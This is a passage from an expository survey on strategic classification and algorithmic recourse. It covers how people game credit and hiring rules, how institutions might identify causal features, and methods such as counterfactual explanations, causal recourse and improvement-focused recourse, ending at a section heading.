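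Bambauer and Zarsky think that gaming rarely makes decisions more accurate, though they set aside rules that are illegal or unethical. They still defend some gaming because it gives people some control over how institutions judge them and can be a form of protest. In 2016, when a rumour spread that police were using Facebook to identify pipeline protesters at Standing Rock in North Dakota, more than a million users said they were there too, which made the information useless. If enough borrowers gamed a credit score, lenders might similarly have to treat them all alike. Reliable borrowers would then pay more so that others could pay less. People who agree on how well the score predicts repayment can still disagree about whether that is fair, because the answer depends on how they think society should share risk.

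Gaming also doesn't help everyone equally when a rule is bad, because it takes time, money and information, and some people refuse to lie. Bambauer and Zarsky expect people to call it cheating when poorer people do it and shrewdness when richer people do. They count SAT test-taking courses as gaming because the courses raise scores on this American college admissions test without making students much better prepared for college.

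## Can data show which features are causal?

A firm that wants to reward only real improvement has to know which features are causal. It may be unable to learn this from its records, because two different causal structures can produce exactly the same records. Let X be an applicant's open-source contributions and Y their skill, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- In one world, contributing teaches people to program. X is a standard normal variable and Y := 0.6X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.64.
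- In the other, skilled people contribute more. Y is a standard normal variable and X := 0.6Y + noise, again with variance 0.64.

In both worlds, each variable has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.6. The means, variances and correlation fully determine a joint normal distribution of two variables, so we could not tell the worlds apart even with a billion records. But if every applicant raised X by 1, average skill would rise by 0.6 in the first world and stay the same in the second. The data also fit a third world, where X and Y share a cause and neither affects the other.

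Recording more features helps only partly. In the hiring model, training X leads to skill Y, which leads to GitHub activity Z. Among people of equal skill, training and activity are then uncorrelated, which rules out some graphs, such as one where training and activity are separate causes of skill. But the same chain running backwards fits the data just as well:

Z := V₁

Y := 2Z/3 + V₂

X := Y/2 + V₃

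Here the V's are independent normal noise terms with variances 3, 2/3 and 1/2. In this model, an applicant who adds 3 units of commits gains 2 units of skill. The firm might reject this model because most people train before they build up a GitHub history, but that knowledge comes from outside the correlations.

Yan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes recover the whole graph from passive data if they make stronger assumptions about the equations and the noise. Suppose X causes Y, and both X and the noise in Y have uniform distributions instead of normal ones. Y then has the same spread at every value of X, but X has less spread at extreme values of Y than in the middle. Researchers can infer the causal direction from this asymmetry if the noise doesn't depend on the cause and nothing hidden affects both variables.

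### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues consider a designer who has only passive data. The designer knows the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, and how hard each possible change would be for people to make. The designer must either return a rule that raises the average outcome, so that I(f) is above zero, or report that no such rule exists. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always do this could also find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, if they knew which variables were directly connected, by solving one design problem per connection.

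For the connection between contributions and skill, the proof runs as follows:

1. Make skill the outcome. Set the costs so that changing contributions is free and changing anything else costs more than any score is worth.
2. Ask the designer for a rule that induces improvement.
3. If contributions affect skill, some change in contributions raises average skill, and a rule can reward exactly that change. The designer must therefore return a rule.
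4. If skill affects contributions, no change in contributions can alter skill, because these graphs don't allow loops. The designer must report that no rule exists.

The designer's answer therefore shows which variable causes the other. The best change may depend on where a person starts, but the rule's inputs describe only where they end up. Miller and colleagues address this by adding a copy of each person's original contributions to the inputs, like last year's record, which people can't feasibly alter.

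In the two worlds above, the designer would receive the same data and costs, but would have to return a rule in one and report failure in the other. No procedure can do that from these inputs alone, however much data or computing power it uses.

The theorem assumes that whenever one variable affects another, some change in the first raises the average of the second. This assumption holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails for a course that raises the skill of half its students exactly as much as it lowers the skill of the other half, if nobody can tell beforehand who will benefit. The course affects skill, but a decision rule can't raise average skill by encouraging people to take it.

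Miller and colleagues prove a similar result about cost functions. Several earlier models, including the one Milli and colleagues used to study social burden, assume that a change takes effort only if it makes a person better qualified. Anyone who could write down such a cost function for a real population could identify the causal features by checking which changes take effort.

They add that their theorems "are not hardness results per se", since a designer could learn the causes in some other way. The theorem also covers only a designer who succeeds for every graph and every set of costs. A single firm may find one good rule without learning the direction of any arrow in the graph, either by luck or because its proxy is hard to fake.

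### Publishing different rules

A firm that can change its hiring rule can learn more than it could from old records alone, because each new rule gives people a reason to change different features. To find out whether contributing improves skill, the firm could reward contributions for one hiring season and test whether applicants' skill rises.

Shavit and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for finding the rule that produces the most improvement:

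1. Publish no rule, and measure the average outcome.
2. For each feature, publish a rule that rewards only that feature. Let a new group of people respond, and measure their average outcome.
3. Subtract the average in step 1 from each average in step 2, and give each feature a weight proportional to the difference.

This takes d + 1 rounds for d features, or one round if the firm applies the rules to separate groups at the same time. The firm doesn't need to know how hard each feature is to change, or how many causes it doesn't record. The proof assumes that outcomes are linear in the features and that the effort of changing features is quadratic in the size of the change.

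In the hiring model, suppose that training and generating activity have the same standard quadratic cost, and that applicants know training also leads to more commits. The table shows how much each average rises when the firm puts one unit of weight on a single feature.

| Feature rewarded | Rise in training | Rise in GitHub activity | Rise in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GitHub activity | 1 | 2 | 1 |

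When the firm rewards activity, applicants add one unit of training, which brings one unit of activity with it, and separately generate another unit of activity. Skill rises by 1 in both rows, so the procedure gives the two features equal weight. That rule is good for encouraging improvement, but the firm still hasn't learned that GitHub activity doesn't cause skill. Another procedure from Shavit and colleagues estimates causal effects by leading people to vary their features more widely and then fitting an ordinary regression. It works only if the institution records every cause.

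The experiment also makes decisions worse while it lasts, because a rule that rewards one feature ignores everything else about a person. Shavit and colleagues recommend it mainly where outcomes are known quickly, as with short-term creditworthiness. A lender that tried one rule at a time and waited a year for repayments would need eleven years to test ten features.

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, doubt that a bank would ignore most of what it knows about its customers just to learn which features matter. They ask what a bank could learn from ordinary retraining instead. In their example, an applicant's school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day both predict success at university in past data. If the university rewards both, some families will rent expensive cars. Rented cars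 don't improve anyone's results, so the correlation between cars and success weakens, and cars get less weight the next time the university fits its rule. Students who work harder at school do better at university too, so grades keep their weight.

Under their assumptions, the fitted weights approach the true effects of every feature that enough people have changed. But retraining can fail to find the effects of features that nobody changes. Suppose two features both affect the outcome, with true weights of 1 and 2, and everyone starts with the same record. If the first rule favours the weaker feature, everyone changes only that one. The refitted rule correctly gives it a weight of 1, but the stronger feature is still the same for everyone, so its effect can't be estimated. A common way of choosing between equally good fits sets the stronger feature's weight to 0, so people never have a reason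 to change it.

Bechavod and colleagues fill gaps in the data by putting a large weight on whatever features the data don't cover, so that people try changing them. But this brings back some of the blind experimentation that retraining was meant to avoid.

Retraining can also mislead when people falsify their records. If students cheat in an exam, they get higher marks without learning more, so the exam looks non-causal even if studying for it would have taught them a lot.

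The proof also assumes that the unrecorded causes of the outcome are unrelated to the recorded features. The hiring model breaks this assumption, because GitHub activity reflects talent that the firm can't record. When a random half of the applicants added 4 units of activity, refitting the rule reduced the weight on activity from 1/2 to 1/6, although its true effect is 0. Retraining improved the predictions, but a firm that read the weights as causal effects would still wrongly believe that generating commits makes people better programmers.

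### The published rule as an instrument

Economists' standard way to deal with hidden shared causes is to look for an instrumental variable, something that shifts a feature for reasons unrelated to people's backgrounds. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) point out that a published decision rule that changes can serve as one.

Suppose that family background affects both SAT scores and college grades. Comparing students with high and low scores then mixes the effect of the score with the effect of the family. To separate them, the university can vary the weight its published formula gives to the SAT. If a higher weight raises the average score by 40 points and the average college grade by 0.02, the estimated effect is 0.02/40 per point, or 0.05 per hundred points. If grades don't change, the estimate is zero.

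The method works only if the published weights affect people's features, affect the outcome only through the recorded features, and are unrelated to people's backgrounds. The university can meet the last condition by drawing the weights at random. Past changes to a rule may not meet it. For example, if a lender tightens its rule in a recession, the recession itself will change repayment.

With several features, the calculation is called two-stage least squares:

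1. Estimate how each feature responds to each published weight.
2. Estimate how the outcome responds to each published weight.
3. Find the effects of the features that turn the first set of responses into the second.

The table above already contains both sets of responses. Let p be the effect on skill of a unit of training, and q the effect of a unit of GitHub activity. The first row gives p + q = 1 and the second gives p + 2q = 1. The solution, p = 1 and q = 0, is correct. The firm knows from this that activity has no effect on skill, even though rewarding activity raises skill as much as rewarding training does.

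To test the method, Harris and colleagues started from real admissions data on 1,000 students but set the true effects themselves, so that an extra point of high school GPA (grade point average) raised college GPA by 0.5 and the SAT had no effect. They simulated applicants from advantaged and disadvantaged backgrounds, who differed in their starting marks, their expected college grades and how easily they could improve. Over 5,000 rounds with one applicant each, ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college GPA by about 0.05, and more data did not reduce the error. The instrumental estimate approached the true value, and its error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of applicants.

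The simulation shows that the method can recover an answer the researchers built into the simulated data. It is not evidence about the real SAT, and the researchers' plain-language account on AIhub describes the data as purely illustrative.

The instrumental method fails if people respond to the rule by changing something relevant that the institution doesn't record. In Shavit and colleagues' car insurance example, it would count the careful driving of people who buy a car for the discount as an effect of owning one. It would even get the sign wrong for the motorcycle licence, estimating that a licence raises accident costs, because it would count the recklessness that comes with learning to ride as an effect of the licence.

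Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the rule isn't a valid instrument in such cases. They assume that people can't change the hidden part of their background, which is more plausible for family income than for driving habits. The estimates may still be useful to an insurer that only wants to know how a discount would affect accidents, since a discount for motorcycle licences would lead to more of them.

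A university learns the college grades of only the students it admits. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can undermine the method, because a new rule changes both who gets in and what applicants do. If a higher weight on the SAT brings in more students from rich families, average grades may rise even if nobody has learned more.

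Vo and colleagues give conditions under which a single institution can correct for this, one of which is that effort has the same effect on everyone's features. When several universities compete, each applicant responds to all of their rules at once and then attends at most one. The universities can then recover the true effects only by following a common protocol, which Vo and colleagues think would require a benevolent regulator. Their evidence also comes from proofs and simulations.

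### Finding a good rule without the graph

A firm may not need to know the causes if it can find a good rule directly. Yan and colleagues have one procedure for finding the causes and another for finding a good rule. The first recovers the whole causal graph by scoring one feature at a time. It requires that no hidden variable affects two of the others, that the firm knows which variables are directly connected, and that the first small step of any change takes almost no effort.

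Another of their procedures skips the graph. It assumes that all effects are linear and that effort is proportional to the size of a change. Everyone then spends their whole budget of effort on the single change that raises their score most. If people can change k features, each up or down, the population can respond in at most 2k ways, and the firm can try them all:

1. Publish a rule and its exact opposite, and record how people respond to each.
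2. Publish a new pair of rules under which none of the responses seen so far would alter anyone's score, so that people have to try something else. Repeat until there are no new responses.
3. For each response, calculate the most accurate rule that would still lead people to choose it.
4. Discard every rule that does worse than another on both accuracy and improvement, and choose from those that remain.

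Suppose again that a unit of training takes 200 hours, a unit of generated activity takes 20, and each applicant has 40 hours to spend. The hiring firm would then have two rules to choose from. One gives GitHub activity a small weight, so everyone trains. Average skill rises by 0.2, and the error is about 0.8. The other weights both features equally, so everyone uses the generator. Skill doesn't change, but the error is only 0.5 once the firm subtracts the uniform rise in scores. The firm can find the small weight by observing how applicants respond, without knowing in advance how many hours each change takes.

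This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' theorem, because the firm sees outcomes after people adapt, whereas the designer in the theorem sees only passive data. But to publish both a rule and its opposite, the firm must at some point score applicants *higher* for having less training. This is harmless in a simulation, but a real applicant might drop out of a degree to raise their score.

### Experimenting on applicants

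Any experiment of this kind applies a worse rule to some people to learn something. If a university draws its weights at random, two applicants with identical records may get different decisions because they applied in different weeks. Harris and colleagues suggest limiting this unfairness by making small random changes to a reasonable rule, but smaller changes provide less information. Under their guarantee, a university that halves the variance of its weights needs four times as many applicants to be equally sure of the effects.

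They also argue that a rule with non-causal features is itself unfair. Two applicants may have the same causal features and be equally able to improve, but the one who finds it easier to change the non-causal features gets a higher score. Harris and colleagues prove that this gap has no upper limit. A short experiment might therefore be justified if it leads to a better rule, but most of the applicants it harms won't benefit from that rule.

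Smaller effects take longer to detect because the firm has to test more applicants. In the earlier threshold example, training raised average skill across all applicants by only 0.15. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, the firm would have to test the skill of about 1,400 applicants under the new rule and another 1,400 for comparison. An effect half as large would require four times as many applicants.

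### Tests on real data

Recent work has not shown that these methods work on real applicants. In 2026, Góis and colleagues simulated the outcomes for their tests, and Shrivastava and colleagues did not try to identify which features are causal.

The Kenyan phone experiment by Björkegren and colleagues comes closest to a real test, because the researchers randomly assigned payments for changing phone use. Participants had to opt in each week before seeing the offer, so they couldn't decline offers they disliked. This is a sound way to carry out the first stage of the instrumental method, which measures how features respond to a rule. The researchers also found that paying for one behavior could change another. For example, paying people for missed incoming calls led them to send more texts, presumably to ask friends to call.

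But the experiment had no second stage, because financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans and measuring repayment. They have continued the study under the title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). A full test would vary the rule for real borrowers or job applicants and then measure their repayment or skill, and nobody seems to have published one.

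Even a good instrument and real outcomes may not show which features are causal. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) uses data from Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, in which researchers randomly chose who was offered a place. To look for causes of later health among 36 variables recorded before or during the first year, the analysis searched for sets of variables whose relationship with health was the same whether or not people had been offered a place, as it should be for the true causes. It could not rule out an effect of zero for any variable. The offer of a training place is a much stronger intervention than a small change to a scoring formula, so a firm that varies its formula slightly should expect even less conclusive results, unless it has far more applicants.

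## Which changes can a rejected person feasibly make?

Instead of leaving rejected people to work out for themselves how to respond to a rule, an institution can tell them which changes would get them accepted. Researchers call a set of such changes recourse. Early methods looked for the smallest change to a record that would reverse the decision, and later ones added conditions to exclude advice nobody could follow.

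### The nearest accepted record

Suppose a lender rejects someone who earns £30,000 a year, but would have accepted them if they earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call a statement of this kind a counterfactual explanation. It gives new values for some features that would have changed the score if the rest of the record had stayed the same. Usually many such statements are true, so they look for the accepted record x′ that is closest to the person's own record x:

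minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept

The distance d is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. The nearest record by this measure tends to differ from the person's own in only a few features, which makes it easy to explain.

Wachter and colleagues wanted their explanations to help people contest decisions and to show them what to change to get a better result. They tested the explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. One explanation said that a student would get an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 on the entrance exam and were white. This could help the student contest the decision, since it shows that the rule uses race, but it is useless as advice because the student can't change their race.

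They chose not to use a causal model, partly because accurate ones are hard to build and partly because people checking their records for mistakes don't need one. If a lender has mistyped someone's income, correcting the number changes nothing else about that person. But someone who tries to earn £15,000 more may have to change jobs or move house, and the lender may record those changes too.

### Changes that a person can make

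Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search only for changes that the person can make:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = accept and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes a that someone with record x can feasibly make to it. For example, nobody can choose a new age, and people can gain a PhD but not lose one. In an invented case, a rejected applicant gets three options: go from five credit cards to three, cut their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

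"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" presents a program that, for linear rules, either finds the easiest feasible change that would reverse a rejection or proves that there is none. The paper also shows that a linear rule offers everyone some recourse if people can change all of its features, unless it makes the same decision about everyone. But features that people can change may also be easy to game. Opening two accounts might take an afternoon and probably does little for anyone's ability to repay.

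### Records that real people have

Even if a person could change each feature on its own, the resulting combination may be very rare. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of advising low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary. Few people with those skills earn that much, so the applicants probably can't. The lender also has little data on whether low-skilled people with high salaries repay, so an applicant who does double their salary may get the loan and then default.

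Their method, also called FACE, looks for a route through the records of real people:

1. Treat each person in the data as a point, and connect people with similar records.
2. Make a connection longer if the two records differ more, or if few people have records in between.
3. Delete connections that stand for impossible changes, or for changes the applicant rules out, such as a divorce.
4. Find the shortest route from the applicant to someone whose record is common enough and whom the rule accepts with enough confidence.

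*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) defines the length of a connection between two records as the integral of −log p along the line between them, where p is the density of the data at each point. FACE can approximate this integral from the density at the midpoint.

FACE's route gives applicants intermediate steps as well as a target, but the steps are different people in the data, not stages in one person's life. Data on adults include people of every height between 160 and 190 centimetres, but no adult can grow from 160 to 190. FACE avoids such routes only if someone has marked height as fixed. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial points and on images of handwritten digits, where it gradually turned a 0 into an 8. We therefore don't know whether applicants could follow its routes.

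*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a related method, Joshi and colleagues' REVISE, which estimates the hidden factors behind each record and allows only new records whose hidden factors are plausible.

### When one change leads to another

Most of these methods treat features as if a person could change each one separately. Karimi and colleagues use a loan example to show what this misses. A lender accepts applicants if

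salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest accepted record has $5,000 more in the bank. But suppose that people save 30 percent of their salary:

balance := 0.3 × salary + U

This applicant's U is $2,500. If their salary rises by $10,000, their balance rises by $3,000, and together these are enough.

| | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance |
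|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Counterfactual explanation: add $5,000 to the balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Causal recourse: raise the salary by $10,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

Causal recourse searches for the cheapest action instead of the nearest record:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x_A) = accept and A ∈ F

A is an intervention such as do(salary = $85,000), and F is the set of feasible interventions. The record x_A includes the intervention's effects on other features, with the person's noise terms unchanged. In the example, Karimi and colleagues' cost function measures each change as a share of the feature's range, and by that measure the raise is about half as large as the extra savings.

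If the causal model is right, causal recourse provably never requires more effort than advice from a counterfactual explanation that also gets the person accepted. For one rejected 32-year-old man in a German credit dataset, the counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. The causal recourse was to wait one year and borrow $1,138 instead of $1,938, which helps only if the smaller loan is enough for what he needs.

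In 2019, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma tried to respect causal links by penalising new records that don't fit the causal equations. Karimi and colleagues object that this discourages direct changes to any feature that has a cause in the model. For example, borrowing $5,000 from relatives violates the savings equation, although the applicant may well be able to do it. The penalty favours changing features that have no causes in the model, often ones like birthplace, age and gender.

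### Four properties of a change

Even if a change is possible for the person, leads to a realistic value, and affects other features, it may not affect the outcome.

| Change | Can the person make it? | Is the new value realistic? | Does it affect other features? | Does it affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open credit cards and never use them | Yes | Yes | Yes, it lowers the share of available credit in use | No |
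| Generate commits automatically | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Double one's salary without new skills | Rarely | No | Yes, it raises savings | Yes |
| Come from a richer family | No | Yes | Yes, it can raise income | Yes |
| Study for a software degree | Yes | Yes | Yes, it raises GitHub activity | Yes |

Unused credit cards meet every condition except the last. A richer family would help many people repay their loans, but they can't choose their family.

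Causal recourse doesn't check whether a change improves the outcome because, as König and colleagues point out, its causal model links the features to one another but leaves out the outcome. In the hiring model, it would correctly account for the extra GitHub activity that training brings, but it would still recommend the commit generator, which raises the score faster. Similarly, a loan from relatives raises an applicant's bank balance and score but leaves them with another debt.

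### Proving that nothing would work

Sometimes a rejected person has no feasible way to get accepted. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, check for this by listing every record that a person could reach, which they call the reachable set:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

Their program finds the smallest feasible change, excludes it, finds the next smallest, and continues until there are none left. It then runs the rule on every record in the set, with three possible results:

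- **Yes:** the rule accepts at least one of the records.
- **No:** the list is complete and the rule rejects every record on it.
- **No conclusion:** the rule rejects every record found so far, but the list is incomplete.

In a small example, a lender knows only whether people have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Once either fact is true of someone, it stays true. The most accurate rule rejects only people who are at least 60 and have applied before. Of the 42 such people in the data, 15 repay their loans, but none can change either fact to avoid rejection.

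A lender can sometimes tell that a person has recourse without running the rule on every record that person could reach. Suppose an applicant could reach the records of 10 percent of the good borrowers in a dataset. A rule that rejected all those records would wrongly reject at least 10 percent of good borrowers, so any rule that wrongly rejects fewer than 10 percent must accept at least one of those records.

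Kothari and colleagues applied the check to three public credit datasets. On home-equity loans, 22 percent of the people rejected by a logistic regression had no recourse, compared with 31 percent for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Boosted trees were about as accurate as the random forest but left only 22 percent without recourse, so a lender could help some applicants just by choosing between similarly accurate rules.

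The number of people who seem to have recourse depends heavily on the constraints. When the researchers used only simple ones, such as that some features can't decrease, about 99 percent of the people rejected by the logistic regression seemed to have recourse. When they added links between features, such as that a person gets older while building up a longer account history, 22 percent had none. Programs that can't handle such links may recommend impossible changes. One of them, DiCE, did so for 42 percent of the people rejected by the boosted trees.

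A "no" is strong evidence that the person can't change the decision, because the check uses only constraints that apply to everyone, and real people face more. It holds only for the current rule, and only if the features take a limited number of values. A "yes" means much less, since the person may be unable to make the change that works, and the check doesn't distinguish real improvement from gaming the rule. Kothari and colleagues suggest using the same check in content moderation, where a "yes" can show that people could evade the rule.

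### How often changing one feature works

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, score each feature by the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to acceptance, taking into account how those changes affect other features. For example, if a rejected 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be accepted with two loans or none, but not with one, the number of loans scores 2/3. If adding a guarantor always leads to acceptance, that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

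If every feature scores 0, either no change would work or the person would have to change at least two features together. Cheon and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on a feature's true responsiveness, because people face constraints that the calculation leaves out. But it is safe to treat the score as an upper bound only when it is 0. If the applicant can afford to pay off only one loan, the one change they can make works, so their true score is 1, not 2/3.

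When the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the home-equity data, 41 percent of rejected applicants could get accepted by changing one feature, 37 percent had to change several, and 22 percent had no recourse. Boosted trees left 53 percent without recourse, far more than Kothari and colleagues found. The two teams' figures match for the other two kinds of rule, so the difference probably comes from how each team fitted the trees.

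US lenders commonly use SHAP and LIME to choose which reasons to give rejected applicants. These methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a score, not whether changing it would help. For the logistic regression, 77 percent of the SHAP explanations listed no feature that could reverse the decision on its own. Leaving out features that nobody can change reduced this share only to 70 percent.

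Even a responsive feature can mislead people who don't know which way to change it. In another dataset, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get a loan by earning at least 581 less, but not by earning more. Earning less would probably make them less able to repay.

### From features to actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, doubt that a real lender would use a rule that rewards people for earning less. A lender might require its rule to favour higher incomes, which Cheon and colleagues did not do. But Barocas and colleagues also raise several objections that apply even to sensible rules.

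People change their features by taking actions, and one action can change several features. Suppose a lender scores income and time in the current job, and advises an applicant to earn more. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their time in the job falls to zero, and the lender may reject them again. If they stay and wait for a raise, both features increase, so a smaller raise is enough. The applicant may not even know that time in the job counts. Barocas and colleagues see gaming as a special case of this problem, in which the person changes a feature in a different way from the one the institution had in mind.

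Distance in the data is also a poor measure of effort. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count as much as a year in the same job, while in another's it might take $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, although the applicant's options are the same. The same change also takes some people more effort than others, and people have goals besides getting a loan. Someone who needs better health insurance may be right to change jobs whatever the lender advises.

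To judge which changes are feasible for each applicant, a lender would have to know about applicants' health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy. It could instead offer many options and let applicants choose, but enough options would reveal the decision rule. A lender that picks the advice itself could steer applicants towards the interest rate that earns it the most.

Rules also change, so advice may become outdated before someone can follow it. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must keep even if it has since changed its rule.

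A better causal model could handle the job example. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that one action may change several features at once and leave this for later work. But no causal model of the features can show which change a particular applicant would find easiest or most worthwhile.

### When the causal model is uncertain

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that advice based on the wrong causal model can take more effort than necessary or not work at all. In the loan example, suppose the applicant saves only 10 percent of any extra pay. A $10,000 raise then adds $1,000 to their balance, and their total rises by $15,000 instead of the $25,000 they need, so they don't get the loan even though they followed the advice. Adding $5,000 to their balance would have worked whatever their saving habits.

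One solution is to allow for a range of possible equations. Suppose the share of extra pay that similar applicants save is normally distributed, with a mean of 30 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A $10,000 raise is then enough for only half of them. To give an applicant a 95 percent chance of success, the lender would have to advise a raise of about $14,900.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* also proposes estimating an action's average effect among people similar to the applicant. This requires the causal graph but not the exact equations, and the estimate is less specific to the applicant. It can still be too high if the graph leaves out a shared cause of pay and savings, such as carefulness. Karimi and colleagues had the same problem with the German credit data because they estimated their causal equations by ordinary regression.

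*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, from July 2026, adds the outcome and retraining to the model. A lender fits a linear rule, recommends each person's best response to it, and then refits the rule to the people who followed the advice. The aim is to find a stable rule, which stays the same after this refitting. For a rule with weights w, the advice is

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

C describes how hard the features are to change, κ how strongly people respond, and G how a change in one feature affects the others. As with any best response, the formula doesn't include effects on the outcome. Those effects matter only when the lender refits the rule, which can reduce the weight on features that people change without improving the outcome.

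Refitting provably leads to a stable rule only when people respond very weakly, with κ up to about 10⁻⁸. In tests, refitting often stabilized at much higher values of κ, but on one of the two datasets full refitting did not stabilize once κ reached 5.

That dataset was a partly artificial set of loan applicants, and the other held records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. In both cases, the researchers calculated the outcomes from the features. For the Taiwanese customers, they replaced actual defaults with predicted probabilities of default and estimated each feature's effect by regression. Features that predicted the outcome therefore also counted as causes of it. Neither test included anything like the commit generator, so the tests provide little evidence for the paper's claim that its approach reduces gaming.

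## Does following the advice improve the outcome?

Causal recourse can send an applicant to the commit generator because its causal model leaves out the outcome. In 2022, König and colleagues added the outcome to the model and called the result improvement-focused causal recourse. Their method still looks for the action that takes the person the least effort, but the action now has to make a good outcome likely, whatever it does to the score:

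minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 means a good outcome. The required probability of a good outcome, γ, is adjustable, and the researchers tried values from 0.75 to 0.95. Changing a non-causal feature does not make a good outcome more likely, so the method recommends changing only causes.

### Advice for one person or for a group

The method has two versions, which need different amounts of causal knowledge. The individual version needs a full structural causal model and estimates the probability in three steps:

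1. Work out from the person's record what their noise terms probably are. Nobody has observed the outcome yet, so do this once as if it were good and once as if it were bad, and weight the two answers by the rule's score.
2. Set the features that the action changes to their new values.
3. Recompute the outcome many times with the person's own noise terms, and count how often it is good.

The subgroup version requires only the causal graph, as long as no hidden cause affects two of the variables. It averages over people who share all the features that the action can't affect. For example, a hospital that records visitors' postcodes, vaccinations and symptoms would estimate the effect of vaccination among people with the same postcode. It can't also match on symptoms, because vaccination affects them. Vaccinated people with a bad cough are ill despite the vaccine, so they are poor evidence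 of what would happen if someone who is coughing now had been vaccinated.

In the hiring model, suppose the job requires a skill of at least 1 and an applicant has average training and average GitHub activity. Judging by this record, their skill is about 0, with a variance of 1/2. To give them a 95 percent chance of reaching the required skill, the individual version recommends 2.16 more units of training. The subgroup version ignores GitHub activity because training affects it. It therefore has to allow for a variance of 1, and recommends 2.64 more units.

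The subgroup version gives the same advice to an applicant with average training and an activity of −2, whose skill is probably about −1. This applicant would have only an 82 percent chance of reaching the required skill, compared with 99 percent for the first applicant. The promised 95 percent applies to the group as a whole.

### From improvement to acceptance

Someone who has earned a degree on the firm's advice will also want the interview. König and colleagues chose not to require that advice lead to acceptance as well as a good outcome, since that would exclude some of the easier ways to improve just because the rule fails to detect them. They show instead that an accurate rule will accept most people who improve.

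For the subgroup version, the institution can keep its ordinary rule. If people change only causes and there are no hidden shared causes, the group's average score after the action equals its probability of a good outcome, which is at least γ. No score can be higher than 1, and people whom the rule rejects score at most the threshold t. If the rule accepts a share η of the group, then

γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t

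and therefore

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the rule accepts at least 90 percent of the people who follow the advice. The guarantee drops to 50 percent if γ is 0.75 instead, or if γ stays at 0.95 but a stricter lender sets t at 0.9.

The individual version uses information that the ordinary rule doesn't use. For example, an applicant's old record may show talent that doesn't show in their new one. König and colleagues therefore propose a special rule for people who reapply, based on the old record, the action and the new record. The acceptance guarantee for the individual version holds only if the institution uses this rule.

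They also argue that decision-makers can safely promise to reward people for following advice only if the advice leads to improvement. If a firm promises an interview to anyone who adds commits, it will have to interview unqualified people who add them.

### Tests on simulated people

König and colleagues compared their method with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse on four datasets whose causal equations they had written. Two were abstract, with three features each, and the other two imitated programmers' records and Covid screening. They used each method to advise 200 people in each of ten runs. The table gives the share of people who had a good outcome after following the advice. The results are for the individual versions of the methods, with a target of 95 percent where a method has one.

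| Dataset | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% | 49% | 95% |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% | 23% | 96% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Covid screening | 0% | 0% | 95% |

On the programming data, the older methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits, while the new method recommended a degree or more experience. In the first dataset, nobody could game the rule, but the older methods helped only about half of the people because these methods stop as soon as the score reaches 0.5, which means an even chance of a good outcome.

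Improvement usually took more effort than causal recourse. On the programming data, it took about 100 times as much, but this figure depends on how much effort the researchers assigned to each change. They counted one step up in education as equal to 50,000 commits. On the Covid data, improvement took three to four times as much effort. On the second dataset, with a target of 75 percent, it took no more effort than causal recourse.

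The subgroup version was less reliable. On the Covid data, the target was a good outcome in 75 percent of cases, but the actual rate was 61 percent. König and colleagues explain that this version averages over a group that can include people the rule had already accepted, who tend to have better prospects than the people who need advice.

The researchers also checked whether the advice would satisfy other models they had fitted to the same data with about the same accuracy. On the first three datasets, with the target at 95 percent, these models accepted 60 to 76 percent of people who had followed the older advice and 96 to 99 percent of those who had followed the new advice. On the Covid data, the older advice did slightly better, because every model seems to have relied on symptoms.

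### What happens after retraining

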